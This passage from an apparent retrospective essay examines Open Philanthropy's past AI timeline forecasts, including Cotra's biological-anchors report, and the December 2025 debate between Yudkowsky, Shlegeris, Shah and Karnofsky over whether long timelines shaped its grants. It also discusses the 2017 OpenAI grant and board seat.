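The transformer study would probably have found something close to the 2020 scaling law for loss. By giving each model the same tests, the researchers could also have seen whether abilities improved as loss fell. They could not have seen GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared in models about a hundred times larger than the first GPT. The compute study would have shown that the record had stalled while language models were growing quickly, which might have raised or lowered a forecast.

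A funder that expects a study to raise its forecast should raise the forecast immediately, so the value of a study comes from being able to respond to either result. Suppose the budget for AI and other risks is $40 million a year, and a study will move the forecast from 10% to either 8% or 12%, with equal chances. In the allocation model, being able to adjust the allocation is worth about 0.5% of the budget, or $200,000 a year. A study with a one in four chance of showing that the right figure is 25%, and that otherwise shows it is 5%, would be worth about 7% of the budget, or nearly $3 million a year.

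The available studies were closer to the weaker case, but they would still have roughly paid for themselves within a few years, even without counting any help in choosing projects or benefit to other donors. Publishing them might have done harm, though, since clear scaling results could have encouraged companies to build larger models sooner.

The funder did pay for some information. It gave grants in 2016 and 2018 to AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher surveys, and commissioned the Metaculus tournament in 2019. But more research could have misled it by measuring the wrong quantity. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the best measurement of algorithmic progress in 2020 tracked how little compute new methods needed to match AlexNet, which was easy by then. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that it was faster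 at the frontier. If the funder had bought the AlexNet study in 2019, it would have had a precise estimate that was too low for frontier models.

### The biological-anchors forecast

The AlexNet study was one input to the forecast at the centre of the 2025 dispute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a report that estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She first estimated how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. One guess, or "anchor", was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another was the computation all animal brains performed throughout evolution. Others assumed a neural network with roughly the capacity of a brain, and differed in how long the network would have to work on a task before learning whether it had succeeded.

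Cotra's central estimates of the computation required ranged from 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for evolution, while GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10²³. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also projected the price of computation and the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run. Each anchor's date was the year when that sum would buy the required computation. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined the results into one forecast.

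Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, gives that forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives slightly different figures for the same forecast, 18% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. In the allocation model, an 18% chance gives AI 64% of the budget, so a forecast with a median decades away could still support a large early commitment.

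*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's predictions for the growth of spending and the falling price of computation were close. It criticises her for giving important inputs such as algorithmic progress fixed values instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the date was. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Cotra has since written that her timelines have become substantially shorter.

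It is still unclear whether the median was wrong, partly because her definition required software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a median of about 2050 for such a change remained reasonable.

### The charge of December 2025

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that long timelines had determined Open Philanthropy's funding and crowded out better views. His main example was Cotra's median estimate of about 30 years. He also accused the funder of underrating the danger, citing a report by Joe Carlsmith, another of its researchers, that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He remembered staff telling him in person that these reports represented the funder's view and would influence whether MIRI, the institute he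 founded, got grants.

He asked for evidence against this: cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the danger had controlled substantial funding, or in which the funder had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff had been free to disagree would not be enough. He also did not count the public statement of a 10% chance by 2036 in the funder's favour. He compared it to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of the ship going down within a week.

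Three of the people who replied at length had relevant experience. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded. Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, had worked at the Berkeley centre while the funder supported it. He was the researcher who remembered a staff member refusing to state a belief for fear of influencing grantees. Karnofsky had overseen the grants. All three had some stake in the answer, as did Yudkowsky, whose institute had received only modest grants.

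Shlegeris denied that long timelines had determined how the money was spent. He believed that most of the AI safety funding was aimed at cases where AI arrived within 30 years and the risk was above 10%, because many staff thought they could do more good in those cases. People can plan for something they think probably won't happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Shlegeris said that a funder planning only for late arrival and low risk would have made very different grants.

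Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that the funder's view around 2020 could fairly be summarised as a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought a shorter timeline would have made little difference to its grants for technical research, for much the same reason Shlegeris gave. He defended biological anchors as a flawed way to predict timelines that was still better than the alternatives, and admitted that the evidence for one of its central assumptions was thin. He also gave the funder credit for acting on a serious chance of AI within two decades when almost everyone else expected it to take much longer.

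He pointed to a later Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and reached earlier dates. The report's basic model had existed since at least December 2021, according to an engineer on the project, though its publication two months after ChatGPT might make it look as though the funder had waited until short timelines were respectable.

Karnofsky, who had thought even a 10% chance justified urgent action, compared a grantmaker to a trader who must decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk. The trader does not need to estimate the probability of every possible future price.

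Documents from the time support part of this defence, since the 2016 plans for AI and the 2017 case for funding OpenAI both relied on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Cotra's report also cannot have influenced any grant made before 2020. Recollections from 2025 are weaker evidence, because everyone involved knew by then how AI had progressed.

### What about Oxford and the staff's own fears?

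Yudkowsky had made the same charge against Oxford's effective altruists. Ord replied on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* with results from 2017, when eight people from his institute drew curves showing when they expected general AI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, was much earlier than Cotra's later forecast.

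William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" that year, when two or so leading safety researchers argued that general AI might be only five years away. He recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff tended to say 10 to 20 years. He remembered Ord's median as 15 years, but the curve from the time shows 17, which is one reason to trust the dated curves more than his other recollections.

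Ord's results refute a simple version of the charge against Oxford. They do not meet Yudkowsky's test for Open Philanthropy, because the eight people did not control its money. Evidence from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's 2016 timeline review and later led its AI governance grantmaking, comes closer. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he said that since 2010 he had personally thought that if anyone built superintelligence under something like current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He wrote this long afterwards, but it suggests that at least one person with influence over grants was much more worried than the published reports conveyed. However, he was describing the danger of superintelligence and gave no date for its arrival.

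### Yudkowsky's answers

In the main discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accepted little of the defence. He argued that a funder that calls catastrophe distant and unlikely, then pays for research just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed both the selection of who got money and grantees' habit of adapting to their funder, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky's account badly misdescribed the staff's attitudes.

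Yudkowsky also doubted that the funder had made others take the danger more seriously. He thought only ChatGPT had done that, and that afterwards the funder's views did much more harm than good. He said the funder showed its preferences in a later contest for essays challenging its views, by giving all the prize money to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk.

The effect on readers probably varied. When most people expected AI to take much longer, or had not thought about it, a large funder's 10% estimate was a reason to pay attention. One commenter recalled that Cotra's report had pushed some effective altruists away from dates after 2100. But the same report could have reassured someone who already expected AI by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo instead used it to move toward earlier dates, going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, changing the inputs he disagreed with,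 and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that a method which can yield either 2030 or 2050 probably reflects what its user already believed. Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuitions.

Yudkowsky thought the right response to such uncertainty was to admit ignorance. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had himself implied dates, including in a 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he had called the bet not very serious. Even if a funder publishes no numerical forecast, the size of its AI budget implies some view of how urgent AI is.

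Cotton-Barratt described the disputed reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest, but said they had not recognised the hard problem of keeping their beliefs from being influenced by what pleased funders and friends.

The replies are more convincing about which projects the funder chose than about how many it should have paid for. In the Cotton-Barratt example, a 10% chance of early arrival can be enough to dominate the choice of projects, but raising that chance to 25% still makes AI work considerably more valuable overall. Shah limited his claim to technical research grants, so it doesn't address whether a funder with shorter timelines should have moved more money from other causes or hired more staff to find AI projects.

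### Would acting on shorter timelines have gone worse?

Karnofsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that forecasting well and deciding well are different skills. Suppose one grant does 6 units of good if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late, while another does 10 if AI arrives early and none if it arrives late. The second is better only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 5 ÷ 9, or about 56%, so a funder who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should both choose the first. *Enough about AI timelines* makes a related argument, that a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile already. This point applies less to the size of a budget, because in the allocation model every change in the forecast changes the best split, though small errors do little harm.

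He went further and claimed that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would often have led to worse results. As he remembered it, many of them wanted the funder to spend more aggressively on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and put less effort into policy. Some measured success by "how much money you can shove out the door".

The example of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, gives some support to the case for moving faster, because MIRI took the possibility of early AI more seriously than almost anyone. But a commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, argued that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have funded a bad strategy, a small team's attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI. A fast-moving funder could easily have put millions into that plan. The Georgetown centre, which received the largest AI grant of the period,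 might have received less if the funder had turned away from policy, but nobody has shown how much the centre has reduced the danger.

Karnofsky named few specific decisions, and he was judging advice that he had declined to follow. His comparison is also too narrow, because a funder that expected AI sooner did not have to adopt the plans of everyone else who did. It could have given more to the Berkeley centre, supported more doctoral students, or paid for the studies of compute and language models described above. None of these required trusting MIRI's research or rushing to spend the whole reserve. He makes a good case against one way of acting on a shorter timeline, but these other options seem better than at least some of what the funder did with the money it held back.

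### The OpenAI grant as a test

The 2017 grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, is the clearest case of the funder acting on a short timeline. It rested on a prediction that OpenAI would be influential if transformative AI came early. Ord's analysis lends some support to taking the seat. He thought influence was worth acquiring early because one can use it on whichever problem later proves important.

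The prediction was good. OpenAI became one of the most influential AI companies in the world, and its language models started much of the later boom. People who agree on that still disagree about the grant. Supporters say the board seat gave people concerned about safety a voice at an important time. Critics say the funder's endorsement brought talented people to a company that sped up the AI race. Karnofsky has since called it highly debatable whether OpenAI has done more harm than good. The board's power was also limited. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

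These events can't show whether the decision was right in 2017, but the main risk was visible then. OpenAI was trying to build general AI, so helping with its safety work might also speed up its progress toward that goal. Since OpenAI had much richer backers, most of the grant's effect, good or bad, would come through the board seat and the endorsement.

A shorter timeline made a grant's possible benefit and possible harm larger without showing which would be greater. Open Philanthropy's imaginary grant had a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of equal harm. If an earlier arrival date doubles both the benefit and the harm, the grant's expected value rises from 20 to 40. With the two chances swapped, it falls from −20 to −40.
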